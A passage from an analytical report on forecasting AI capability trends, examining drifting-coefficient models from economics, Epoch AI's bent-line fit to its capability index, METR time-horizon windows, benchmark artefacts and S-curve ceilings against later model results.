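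Several of these differences are also small enough to be due to chance. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, which is realistic when both use the same inflation history, the ratio of their mean squared errors over 118 independent forecasts will fall between 0.85 and 1.17 in 95% of cases. The test has about that many forecasts at one quarter ahead, and DMA's best and worst results at that horizon, 0.84 and 1.17, lie at the edges of this range. Forecasts eight quarters ahead overlap, and the test period contains only about 15 separate two-year stretches. With 15 independent forecasts, the range widens to roughly 0.6 to 1.6.

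The switching method itself did better with all 443 predictors. Its error was then 1 to 7% below the simple autoregression's one quarter ahead and 38 to 57% below it eight quarters ahead. With only the five factors, it did worse than the autoregression in six of the 16 cases, all one or two quarters ahead. Koop and Korobilis set the shrinkage strength by hand, using a different value for each number of predictors. These forecasts suggest that time-varying selection is most useful when there are hundreds of predictors, but there are about six candidate AI drivers.

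Another simple alternative is an equal-weight average, which gives every regression the same weight at all times. *Forecasting US inflation by Bayesian model averaging* (2009) notes that equal weights had given consistently good inflation forecasts in earlier work, but finds that static Bayesian weights generally did better. This supports learning the weights from the data, but does not show that they should also change over time. The comparison of inflation methods from 1960 to 2018 did not include an equal-weight average. Equal weights have an advantage when there are few observations, because they do not have to be estimated.

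### Small models with drift and large models without it

If coefficients seem to drift only because the regression omits a variable, a larger model with constant coefficients might forecast as well as a small model with drifting ones. Feldkircher, Huber and Kastner (2017), in *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable*, tested this on quarterly data for the euro area (116 quarters), Britain (139) and the United States (225). They built models with 3, 7 and 15 variables and scored their forecasts of output growth, inflation and short-term interest rates over 80 quarters.

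For forecasts one quarter ahead, drifting coefficients with well-chosen shrinkage gave the best results at every model size, but their lead shrank as the number of variables grew. In the three-variable models, constant coefficients did worst of the three main specifications. In the 15-variable models, they came close to the best drifting version, except in the United States, where drift still clearly helped. The best shrinkage was stronger in large models than in small ones.

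Most of the small models' gain from drift came in the financial crisis of 2008–2009, when every model's forecasts got worse but those of the best drifting version worsened least. In the euro area and Britain, the gain came mainly from better forecasts of short-term interest rates. The average over 80 quarters therefore mostly reflects a few crisis quarters. In a calm test period, the drifting and constant models might have looked about equally good.

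The ranking changed for forecasts four quarters ahead. Among the small and medium models, a drifting model with very little shrinkage did about as well as its rivals or better, and strong shrinkage hurt accuracy especially during the crisis. Among the large models, the one with little shrinkage did much worse than all the others. No single setting worked for all model sizes and horizons.

Feldkircher and colleagues then let dynamic model selection choose among four specifications at each date, with a forgetting factor of 0.99. Their benchmark was the single specification that turned out best over the whole test period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Selection generally beat this benchmark, mostly during the crisis. In the medium and large models, the drifting versions had high weights during the crisis, and the constant version had a large share of the weight at other times.

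In the large euro-area model, however, selection did worse than the benchmark between 2000 and 2012. Feldkircher and colleagues suggest that the introduction of the euro changed the relationships among the variables and that the weights adapted too slowly. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, a forecast from five years earlier still gets 82% as much weight as the latest one. They propose a lower factor or a sample that starts after 2000. Either might well have helped, but an analyst would have had to know in 2000 that the old data had become misleading. An analyst forecasting AI progress in late 2024 faced the same problem with much less data.

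The study's advice to use sophisticated models for small data and simple models for large data is easy to misapply to AI, because "small" refers to the number of variables. All three countries had more than a hundred quarters of data, so the study does not show that drifting coefficients work well with few observations.

### Coefficients that follow observed signals

Hardy and Korobilis tested their adaptively-varying model on 467 months of American data, from January 1985 to November 2023. The model's three variables were industrial production, inflation and the central bank's interest rate. Its coefficients could change with twelve signals, including measures of financial uncertainty, credit risk and consumer sentiment. They used the first half of the data for the initial estimates, so the test period included both the 2008–2009 crisis and the pandemic. The benchmark was the same three-variable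 model with constant coefficients.

For industrial production, the model's mean squared error was 13% lower than the benchmark's when forecasting three months ahead and 2% lower at nine months, with no improvement at a year or more. For inflation, its error was 13% lower at three months and 4% lower at a year, but 4% higher at two years.

The random-walk models show how much the prior can matter. One version, with a prior that adjusts itself to the data, forecast inflation worse than the constant-coefficient benchmark at every horizon, by 49% at one month and by 6 to 12% at most of the others. Another version, with a prior based on a training sample and a strict limit on movement, matched the benchmark at one month and was 7% better at three. Both versions used the same data and assumed gradual drift. An analyst who tried only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether drifting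 coefficients help.

Hardy and Korobilis also checked whether the signals helped simply because they contained extra information. They summarised the signals in a single factor and added it as an ordinary predictor to the model with constant coefficients. At one month ahead, this model predicted industrial production better than the adaptive model. Its error was 23% below the benchmark's, compared with 10% below for the adaptive model. At three months and beyond, it did worse than the benchmark for both industrial production and inflation. So beyond the shortest horizons, the signals were more useful for changing the coefficients than as predictors.

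On euro area data with ten signals and 199 quarters from 1975 to 2024, the adaptive model reduced the error in one-quarter forecasts of output growth by 61%. A model with constant coefficients whose noise variance could change reduced it by 46%, so most of the improvement did not require coefficients that change over time. At eight quarters ahead, the reductions were 33% for the adaptive model and 32% for the constant-coefficient model. For inflation one quarter ahead, the adaptive model's error was 68% larger than the benchmark's, but the model did better than the benchmark at most longer horizons.

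An analyst of AI progress could also mistake a change in noise for a change in the drivers' effects, because the ECI's uncertainty intervals differ between AI models and the spacing between records changes. A fair test would compare a statistical model with changing effects to one with constant effects and changing noise, as Hardy and Korobilis did.

Hardy and Korobilis report that the largest improvements came in episodes of rapid structural change. Their choice of signals probably helped, because they selected variables that had captured important breaks in the past and that they expected to capture future ones. The test period included the crises of 2008 and 2020, and by 2025 anyone choosing signals knew which indicators had moved in each. In a further test on quarterly American data from 1963 to 2025, with more standard economic and financial signals, the gains for output held up but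 the results for inflation were mixed. They suggest that this may be because the signals were less forward-looking.

### The length of the series

The table lists the number of observations in each study, including those used only for estimation. For simulations run at several lengths, it gives the range.

| Study | Observations | Predictors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and Korobilis, simulation | 50–200 | 4, plus 20–60 signals | Informative signals usually beat a random walk; noise signals lost to it under regime changes |
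| Koop and Korobilis, simulation | 100–500 | 50–200 | With 50 predictors, error 11 times as large at 100 observations as at 500 |
| Lavine and colleagues, simulation | 130 | 2 | Dropping a real driver improved long-range forecasts |
| Kowal and colleagues, simulation | 200 | 20 | More accurate than four rival priors |
| Feldkircher and colleagues, three economies | 116–225 quarters | 3–15 variables | Drift helped most in small models and in 2008–2009 |
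| Hardy and Korobilis, euro area | 199 quarters | 3 variables, plus 10 signals | Large gain for output; loss for inflation one quarter ahead |
| Koop and Korobilis, DMA on American inflation | 236 quarters | 5 factors | Beat a simple autoregression in 11 of 16 cases and a drifting one in 4 |
| Lavine and colleagues, American economy | 312 months | 37–39 | Long-range selection won at 24 months and lost at short horizons |
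| Hardy and Korobilis, United States | 467 months | 3 variables, plus 12 signals | Gains of up to 13% at three months; none for output from a year ahead |
| Raftery and colleagues, rolling mill | About 18,750 samples | Several rival regressions | Forgetting factors from 0.97 to 0.995 made little difference |
| ECI frontier | 17 steps | 6 candidate drivers | No test of these methods |

The frontier series is about a third as long as the shortest series in the table. Of the economic tests, the euro-area test by Feldkircher and colleagues started with the least data. Its first forecasts used about 35 quarters, still twice as many observations as the frontier series has. The best small drifting model in that test gained most of its lead during the financial crisis, after more than 80 quarters.

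If an analyst split the 17 steps in the same proportions as Koop and Korobilis, and Hardy and Korobilis, split their data, eight would go into the initial estimates and nine would remain for scoring. For two equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ratio of their mean squared errors would then have a 95% range of about 0.5 to 2. Nearly all the forecasting gains and losses on economic data in this section fall inside that range. An analyst therefore could not use the frontier data to confirm an improvement of the size these methods have usually achieved, even if the improvement were real. There is even less evidence at longer horizons, because the 39 months from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 contain only three separate one-year forecasts.

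## Breaks in the trend of AI capability

A trend line with a single bend has four parameters: a starting level, a slope before the bend, a slope after it, and the date of the bend. These are easier to estimate from seventeen observations than a regression on six drivers. The date of the bend can rule out any driver that changed only afterward, but it cannot identify the driver responsible.

### Epoch AI's two-segment fit

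Epoch AI fitted a line of this kind to an edition of the ECI that ends in December 2025. The index normally leaves out models released before 2023. To get a longer history, Epoch AI let them in if they had at least three benchmark scores. That gave 149 models released since December 2021, of which 17 set a record. (The series of 18 record-holders described earlier starts with GPT-4 in 2023 and runs to June 2026, so the two overlap only in part.)

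Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. For each date, it found the two joined lines with the smallest sum of squared errors, and it kept the date with the smallest sum overall, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The fit has an R² of 0.965, compared with about 0.94 for a single straight line, and that improvement has to justify two more parameters.

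The two information criteria answer this by adding a penalty to a measure of misfit:

AIC = n × ln(squared errors / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(squared errors / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of observations and k the number of parameters.

| Model | k | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

AIC and BIC both favour the bend. Raising e to half the difference in AIC gives an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1, and the same calculation with BIC gives a Bayes factor of 5.7.

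Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new sets of 17 from the frontier models, with repeats allowed. The line with a bend had the better AIC in 90% of these sets and the better BIC in about 80%. These rates probably overstate the support for a bend, because each set contains about 11 different models on average, and fitting the repeated ones improves a more flexible line's score too much.

The 90% intervals from resampling are 6 to 11 points a year for the early slope and 13 to 18 for the later one. The later slope is between 1.3 and 3.1 times the early one. The interval for the date of the bend runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, a span of 17 months.

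### A correction for small samples

AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter is accurate when observations greatly outnumber parameters. For small samples, statisticians add 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1). Epoch AI did not apply this correction, so the following arithmetic is our own:

one straight line: 48.8 + (2 × 2 × 3)/14 = 48.8 + 0.86 = 49.66

two joined lines: 43.6 + (2 × 4 × 5)/12 = 43.6 + 3.33 = 46.93

evidence ratio: e^((49.66 − 46.93)/2) = 3.9

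The ratio falls from 13.5 to 3.9. Strictly, the variance of the errors is also an estimated parameter, which raises k to 3 and 5. The ordinary penalty rises by 2 points for both models, so these points cancel, but the corrections grow to 1.85 and 5.45. The ratio then falls to e^((5.2 − 3.6)/2), or about 2.2.

Even this comparison is too favourable to the bend, because searching for the bend's date makes overfitting easier than adding one ordinary parameter does. Even if the true trend were straight, a bend at one of the 5,000 dates would fit the noise by chance. No simple formula gives the right penalty for this search. If the date counted as two parameters instead of one, the corrected AIC would favour the straight line by about 5 to 1.

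However, the result also depends heavily on the four oldest models. Their scores range from 104 to 119 within about three months, and Epoch AI warns that the intervals around scores from before 2023 are very wide. This scatter makes every fit look worse and weakens the case for a bend. We repeated the calculation from Epoch AI's published scores with and without these four models, and the table shows the results. We also fitted a quadratic curve as a smooth alternative, because Epoch AI notes that it did not compare the bend with smooth exponential growth. We counted the variance and the date of the bend as one parameter each.

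| Evidence ratio in favour of one bend | 17 models, from December 2021 | 13 models, from GPT-4 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Against a straight line | 2.2 to 1 | About 270 to 1 |
| Against a quadratic curve | 1.2 to 1 | About 20 to 1 |

A sudden change in pace, a gradual change and a steady pace all fit the data from the full set of 17 models almost equally well. A sudden change fits clearly better than the other two when only the 13 newer models are included. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the older models does not substantially change its conclusions.

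The second column also overstates the evidence by treating every score as exact. The early slope depends mostly on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 114.6 to 132.7 in this edition. The frontier gained less than one point in the year before Claude 3 Opus if GPT-4 is placed at its published score of 125.8, but almost seven if its true score was 120. An acceleration is still the better reading of the ECI, but its size depends on one model that few people could test thoroughly against its contemporaries.

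### The bend in METR's data

METR's time horizon gives another estimate of when the trend broke. In its original report, METR mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that this was based on only six data points. A LessWrong contributor later fitted both a single line and two joined lines to the logarithm of the record-setting horizons, and the two joined lines again had the better BIC.

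One reader replied that in his experience the date of such a bend is not robust, and predicted that leaving out some models would shift it by several months. The contributor refitted the lines a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date for the bend was late April 2024. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at or before the start of 2023.

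That spread understates the uncertainty because any two of these samples share most of their models. To correct for this overlap when each sample drops a fifth of the data, statisticians would double the spread, provided the estimate is well-behaved. Epoch AI's own fit to METR's data put the bend in October 2024, with an acceleration of 40%. The dates from two analyses of much the same series thus differ by about half a year.

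Measurement error can easily produce a gap of that size. METR (2026) says its error margins have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes has a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A factor of two is one doubling, which took about seven months on METR's original trend, so an ordinary error can make a model look seven months ahead of or behind the trend. As with the ECI, errors partly cancel in comparisons between models that took the same tasks.

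Another post on the forum, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, compared several curves by AIC. Lines with a break scored better than a straight line or a quadratic curve on the logarithmic scale. This adds little independent support because the post uses the same tasks and largely the same models.

Another respondent to the LessWrong analysis called BIC an arbitrary way to choose between a straight line and a bend, and preferred to start with explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and multiply them by the evidence. With those starting odds, Epoch AI's Bayes factor of 5.7 for the ECI would favour the bend by only 1.4 to 1. Someone who already thought a change of pace likely, given how much developers changed in 2024, would be far more confident in the bend after seeing the same data.

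### Eight curves on four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI replaced penalties with a test of prediction. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning programming tasks.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves:

- one straight line;
- two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others;
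- a line that may bend once, if BIC favours a bend;
- five smooth curves that accelerate, from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicted the later scores, then added one observation and repeated this. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by including all the main numbered releases instead of only those that set records, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

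Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact form of the growth.

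This is better evidence of an acceleration than the AIC comparison, because an overly flexible curve usually predicts badly. It is weaker evidence that the split between reasoning and other models is the right one. In the first ECI round, the training data end in June 2024, before any reasoning model existed, so only the later rounds can test the reasoning line. A forecaster at that time would also have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models, whereas Epoch AI knew by 2026 that the distinction had turned out to be important.

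Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

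The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is therefore easiest to apply. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

### Did reasoning models cause the change?

Taken at face value, the timing rules out reasoning models as the cause of the faster progress. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview and o1-mini, and the 90% interval for that date ends three weeks before their release. The LessWrong contributor noticed the same problem in METR's data, where several models that do not reason at length already lie on the faster trend.

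The dates are weaker evidence against reasoning models as the cause than they seem, because both analyses required the two lines to meet. If capability jumped when reasoning models arrived, connected lines could fit the jump only by steepening before it happened. An Epoch AI update with data from September 2026 shows how large this effect can be. It fits one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, with a slope of 14 points a year, and another to 10 models that set records among non-reasoning models, with a slope of 6 points a year.

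At o1-preview's release on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the other line, and it rises 7.8 points a year faster before rounding. Extended backward, the two lines cross 4.7/7.8, or 0.6, years earlier, in early February 2024. A trend line made of two connected segments would bend around then even if reasoning models had caused the entire change.

The scores are also consistent with this explanation. For the 13 frontier models from GPT-4 onward in the earlier edition, the best-fitting connected lines and two separate lines that split on 12 September 2024 both have a sum of squared errors of about 26.

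One of those scores also looks misdated. The earlier edition lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but the later edition lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro as the next record-holder, the error of the separate lines falls to 14, while the error of the connected lines stays at 26. The data then fit a jump in September better than a bend in the spring.

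A stronger objection comes from the models that don't reason at length. In Epoch AI's update, the best score among them rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11.1 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one.

The scores of these non-reasoning models began rising faster more than six months before the first reasoning model came out, and their later rate is not far below the reasoning models' 14 points a year. This suggests both a general acceleration that began in early 2024 and a jump when reasoning models arrived. The evidence for the general acceleration again depends heavily on GPT-4's uncertain score.

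Commenters on LessWrong offered several explanations for a change in early 2024. One was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't require training a model to write long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for a model of its kind, and some readers suspected such training at the time. Another commenter suggested cleaner training data. This commenter had also considered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, but rejected it because OpenAI had released a model trained that way in 2022.

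At a reader's suggestion, the contributor fitted separate lines to models with and without long reasoning, this time including models that had not set records. He considered the result good evidence that reasoning was responsible, but added that developers might have expanded reinforcement learning at the same time.

That qualification also applies to Epoch AI's split. Epoch AI says its "reasoning" label covers three related changes that happened within a few months: models began to write out reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and models used more compute at run time. Because a single 0-or-1 variable represents all three changes, no regression on it can separate their effects.

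The classification is also approximate. Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model, and all but seven earlier models as non-reasoning. But the use of reinforcement learning is a matter of degree, and a developer could have used a little of it in a model on one side of the cutoff and a great deal in a model on the other.

WeirdML could in principle help separate the effects of the three changes, since they need not affect it equally. If longer reasoning improved performance on every kind of problem, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. It might not have sped up if the gains came from reinforcement learning on particular kinds of programming and mathematics, because WeirdML tests models under unusual conditions. The straight-line trend on WeirdML slightly favours the second explanation, but a year of earlier data is too short to be strong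 evidence.

### Could the tests have produced the acceleration?

All these analyses assume that a point on the scale means the same thing in 2023 as in 2025. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes this and argues that the ECI and METR's horizon may both show a bend in 2024 because of how people built the tests.

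The ECI's mix of benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. From 2024 on, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills where reasoning models are strongest. An index with more of these tests measures more of what the newer models do well. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong from weak models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, judging by the slope the index assigns to each.

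According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR's suite similarly joins SWAA, a set of small computer tasks, to the longer software tasks of HCAST and the research-engineering tasks of RE-Bench. A model must get many steps right to complete a long task. If it has a 90% chance of completing each step, it completes ten in a row 35% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look like faster progress once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones.

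The timing fits this explanation. The original suite had 66 short tasks out of about 170, or 39%. In the scores that Epoch AI lists, GPT-4 and its Turbo versions averaged between 35% and 40% from March 2023 to April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 48% in June 2024, and o1 reached 56% that December. The best models thus moved beyond the range of the short tasks at about the time of the estimated bend. (An average of 39% need not mean that a model solved all the short tasks and no others, so the match is only rough.)

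WeirdML's straight line is also consistent with an artefact in the other measures, because WeirdML is a single benchmark whose makeup did not change in this way. The line could also be straight because reinforcement learning was aimed at other tasks, or because the series was too short to show a real change.

The best reply is that the ECI's formula gives each benchmark its own slope. If a new benchmark separates models more sharply, the formula can attribute this to the benchmark rather than to the models' capabilities, so sharper tests alone should not produce an acceleration. Lewis accepts that his evidence is "far from conclusive", since the same slopes would appear if the benchmarks really had become sharper and the index had corrected for it properly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near the maximum.

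In reply to a comment, he guessed that the acceleration does not depend on the exact shape of the ECI's S-curve either, and that it would shrink only mildly if the index relied on benchmarks older than the models. The commenter had proposed using older benchmarks to test how much of the acceleration comes from newer ones. That test would also leave less data per model, so a weaker acceleration might only reflect more noise.

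However, the formula cannot correct for a change in what the benchmarks measure, so a heavier weight on coding and mathematics could still have raised the measured pace, as in the earlier example. Lewis accepts that this may be reasonable, because harder work may depend more on reasoning. The index would then track the abilities that matter most, but the mix of abilities it measures would change over time.

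In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR staff member, speaking for himself, gave a partial reply about METR's data. He said that many different curves relating success to task length still give an exponential trend in the horizon, and he showed one example. This answers the complaint that METR's logistic curve creates the exponential, but not the complaint about joining short tasks to long ones, which would affect when a bend appears under any of those curves.

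The ECI and METR scores may share an artefact, which is another reason not to treat them as independent confirmations. Such an artefact would also complicate any regression of these scores on the drivers. Reinforcement learning and the share of reasoning-heavy benchmarks both grew from 2024 on, so a regression that omits the changing mix of tests would attribute the effect of that mix to reinforcement learning.

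## How fitted trends held up on later data

A trend that fits past scores well can still forecast badly, so it needs to be checked against models released after it was fitted. Epoch AI fitted its bent line to ECI data up to December 2025, and the five models that have set records since can be used to check it. METR's time horizon and a British series on cyberattack tasks allow similar checks, although the strongest models have reached the upper limit of both test suites.

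### The ECI in 2026

The highest score behind the fit was Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0, on 18 November 2025. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 0.79 years later. The slopes on either side of the bend give these forecasts for that date:

slope after the bend: 154.0 + 15.5 × 0.79 = 166.2

slope before the bend: 154.0 + 8.3 × 0.79 = 160.6

Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. The 90% intervals for the two slopes give forecasts of 164 to 168 at the faster pace and 159 to 163 at the slower pace, so the score is consistent only with the faster pace.

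A forecaster who had seen the 2025 scores would not have used the slope from before the bend, so a fairer comparison is the single straight line through all 17 models, which rises by 10.9 points a year. We extended that line, the bent line and a quadratic curve to the date of each later record, using the scores Epoch AI published with its fit.

| Record-holder | Released | ECI | Bent line | Quadratic curve | Straight line |
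|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.7 | 157.5 | 153.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.9 | 158.8 | 154.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.9 | 161.1 | 155.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.9 | 163.4 | 156.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 166.6 | 167.6 | 159.5 |

The straight line was too low all five times, by an average of 5.4 points. It had typically missed the older scores by about 4 points too, so no single miss is extraordinary, but the new misses are all in the same direction and tend to grow. The bent line and the quadratic curve were each off by 0.7 points on average. The later records therefore strengthen the case that progress sped up, but they don't help to decide whether it did so suddenly or gradually.

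Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it updates the index, so the comparison is slightly imprecise. GPT-5 stays fixed at 150, but the scale above it can stretch or shrink. In the September 2026 edition, Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 points instead of 154.0. Extrapolating the two slopes from 153.1 would have given 165.3 and 159.7. Shifts of about a point matter little for the straight line, but most of the gaps between the other two curves in the table are smaller than that.

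The day of the check matters more. Both lines describe the days on which records fell, so a check made just before a new record will tend to make progress look slow. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between June and the end of August. On 27 August the record was still 162.5, about halfway between the straight line (159.2) and the bent line (166.3). A week later, GPT-6 Astra set a record that almost exactly matched the bent line.

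Epoch AI's newer line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra falls inside this interval, but the interval is nearly nine points wide for a forecast less than three months ahead, so almost any new record would have fallen inside it.

### Choosing the window for METR's time horizon

An estimation window is the stretch of data an analyst uses to fit a trend. It works like a crude forgetting factor that gives full weight to observations inside the window and none to those outside. It involves the same tradeoff between speed and stability.

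In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) gave doubling times for three time windows. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, held the record at the time, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. The table shows each trend projected from Claude Opus 4.5.

| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Forecast for 24 November 2026 |
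|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7.9 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 93 hours |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, above all three forecasts. The forecast fitted to the shortest window came closest, but it still underestimated growth, as the horizon had grown at a rate equivalent to doubling every two months.

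Between the two measurements, on 3 March 2026, METR removed a penalty from its statistical model that had made the success curves too shallow. This lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Only the later measurement, 11 hours 59 minutes, includes the correction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports that METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. If so, the forecasts would have looked worse under the old method.

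The measurement error is too large to rule out any of the forecasts. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Extending the slowest trend from the two ends of that interval gives a range of 3.7 to 15.7 hours, and extending the fastest gives 5.0 to 21.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 falls inside both ranges, even without counting the error in its own score.

The ranking of the windows also depends on a few tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR (2026) found that leaving them out reduces the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is between the forecasts from the two longer windows. Most of the difference comes from a few research-engineering tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap reflects only how much a few tasks can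 affect the estimate.

The shape of the logistic curve can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when its performance improves. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve that drops steeply at long tasks assigns almost no probability to failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% crossing to a longer task length. METR has no tasks above 30 hours that would constrain the far end of the curve.

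Revising the tasks can change the trend even without any new models. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

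Adding new models can have little effect on a trend estimated over a long window. According to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's doubling time since 2023 fell from 131 days to 123 after the February 2026 additions. A forecaster using that window would have underestimated Claude Opus 4.6 and then made almost the same forecast for the next model.

A longer test should separate the windows better, because their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4 after 73 days and by almost five after a year. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The fastest trend reaches 16 hours in April 2026, the middle one in June and the slowest in October, so the measurements become unreliable at about the point where the forecasts are far enough apart to test. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos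 Preview on 8 May, and Metavert puts its time horizon at 16 hours or more. This again favours the shortest window, but METR cannot tell how far above 16 hours the model is.

### A curve with a ceiling

Exponential growth cannot continue forever, and a trend fitted to its early part gives no warning of the end. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that an approaching plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models:

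horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, σ is the logistic curve, and δ₁ and δ₂ set its steepness and position. The estimated inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. METR had rejected a near-term plateau because its own S-curve put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues say they want to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they accept that exponential growth may continue.

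Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, which Ge and colleagues minimised, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a model with a 160-minute horizon counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error on one with a five-minute horizon, so the S-curve mostly follows the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

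The fitted logistic curve has its inflection point in June 2025, where it reaches half its ceiling. The record-setting models on either side of that month were o3, at 91 minutes, and Grok 4, at 110, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. The last model in the study came out on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later and scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, well above that ceiling. METR published that result in December, almost seven weeks before the paper appeared.

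That score alone doesn't refute the curve, since its interval starts at 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's result is stronger evidence against it. METR measured that model on the newer tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a fair comparison should raise the ceiling by about as much, to 310 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 719 minutes, and its score on the private tasks alone, 431 minutes, is also above the raised ceiling. METR's general objection to logistic fits seems right here. When the data cover mainly the rising part of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

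Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, which splits progress between two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base capability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each technology follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The estimated inflection dates are November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. A product of several S-curves can provably keep growing roughly exponentially while new technologies take over from older ones, and then flattens when the last one matures. If AI progress works this way, anyone who extends the exponential is assuming that new technologies will keep arriving.

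The data provide little support for separating base capability from reasoning. The last model without reasoning in the study is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the estimated slowdown in base capability. Every later model combines the two, so METR's scores measure only their product. The estimated slowdown therefore comes from the assumed S-shape.

This two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Claude Opus 4.6 was well above both curves in February. A plateau from July onward would be hard to see in METR's data because of the 16-hour limit. The ECI record rose by 4.5 points between June and September, which is some evidence against a sudden stop. But an S-curve slows gradually after its inflection, so three months of data may not show the slowdown.

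### Cyber capability and incidents

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the longest cyberattack tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

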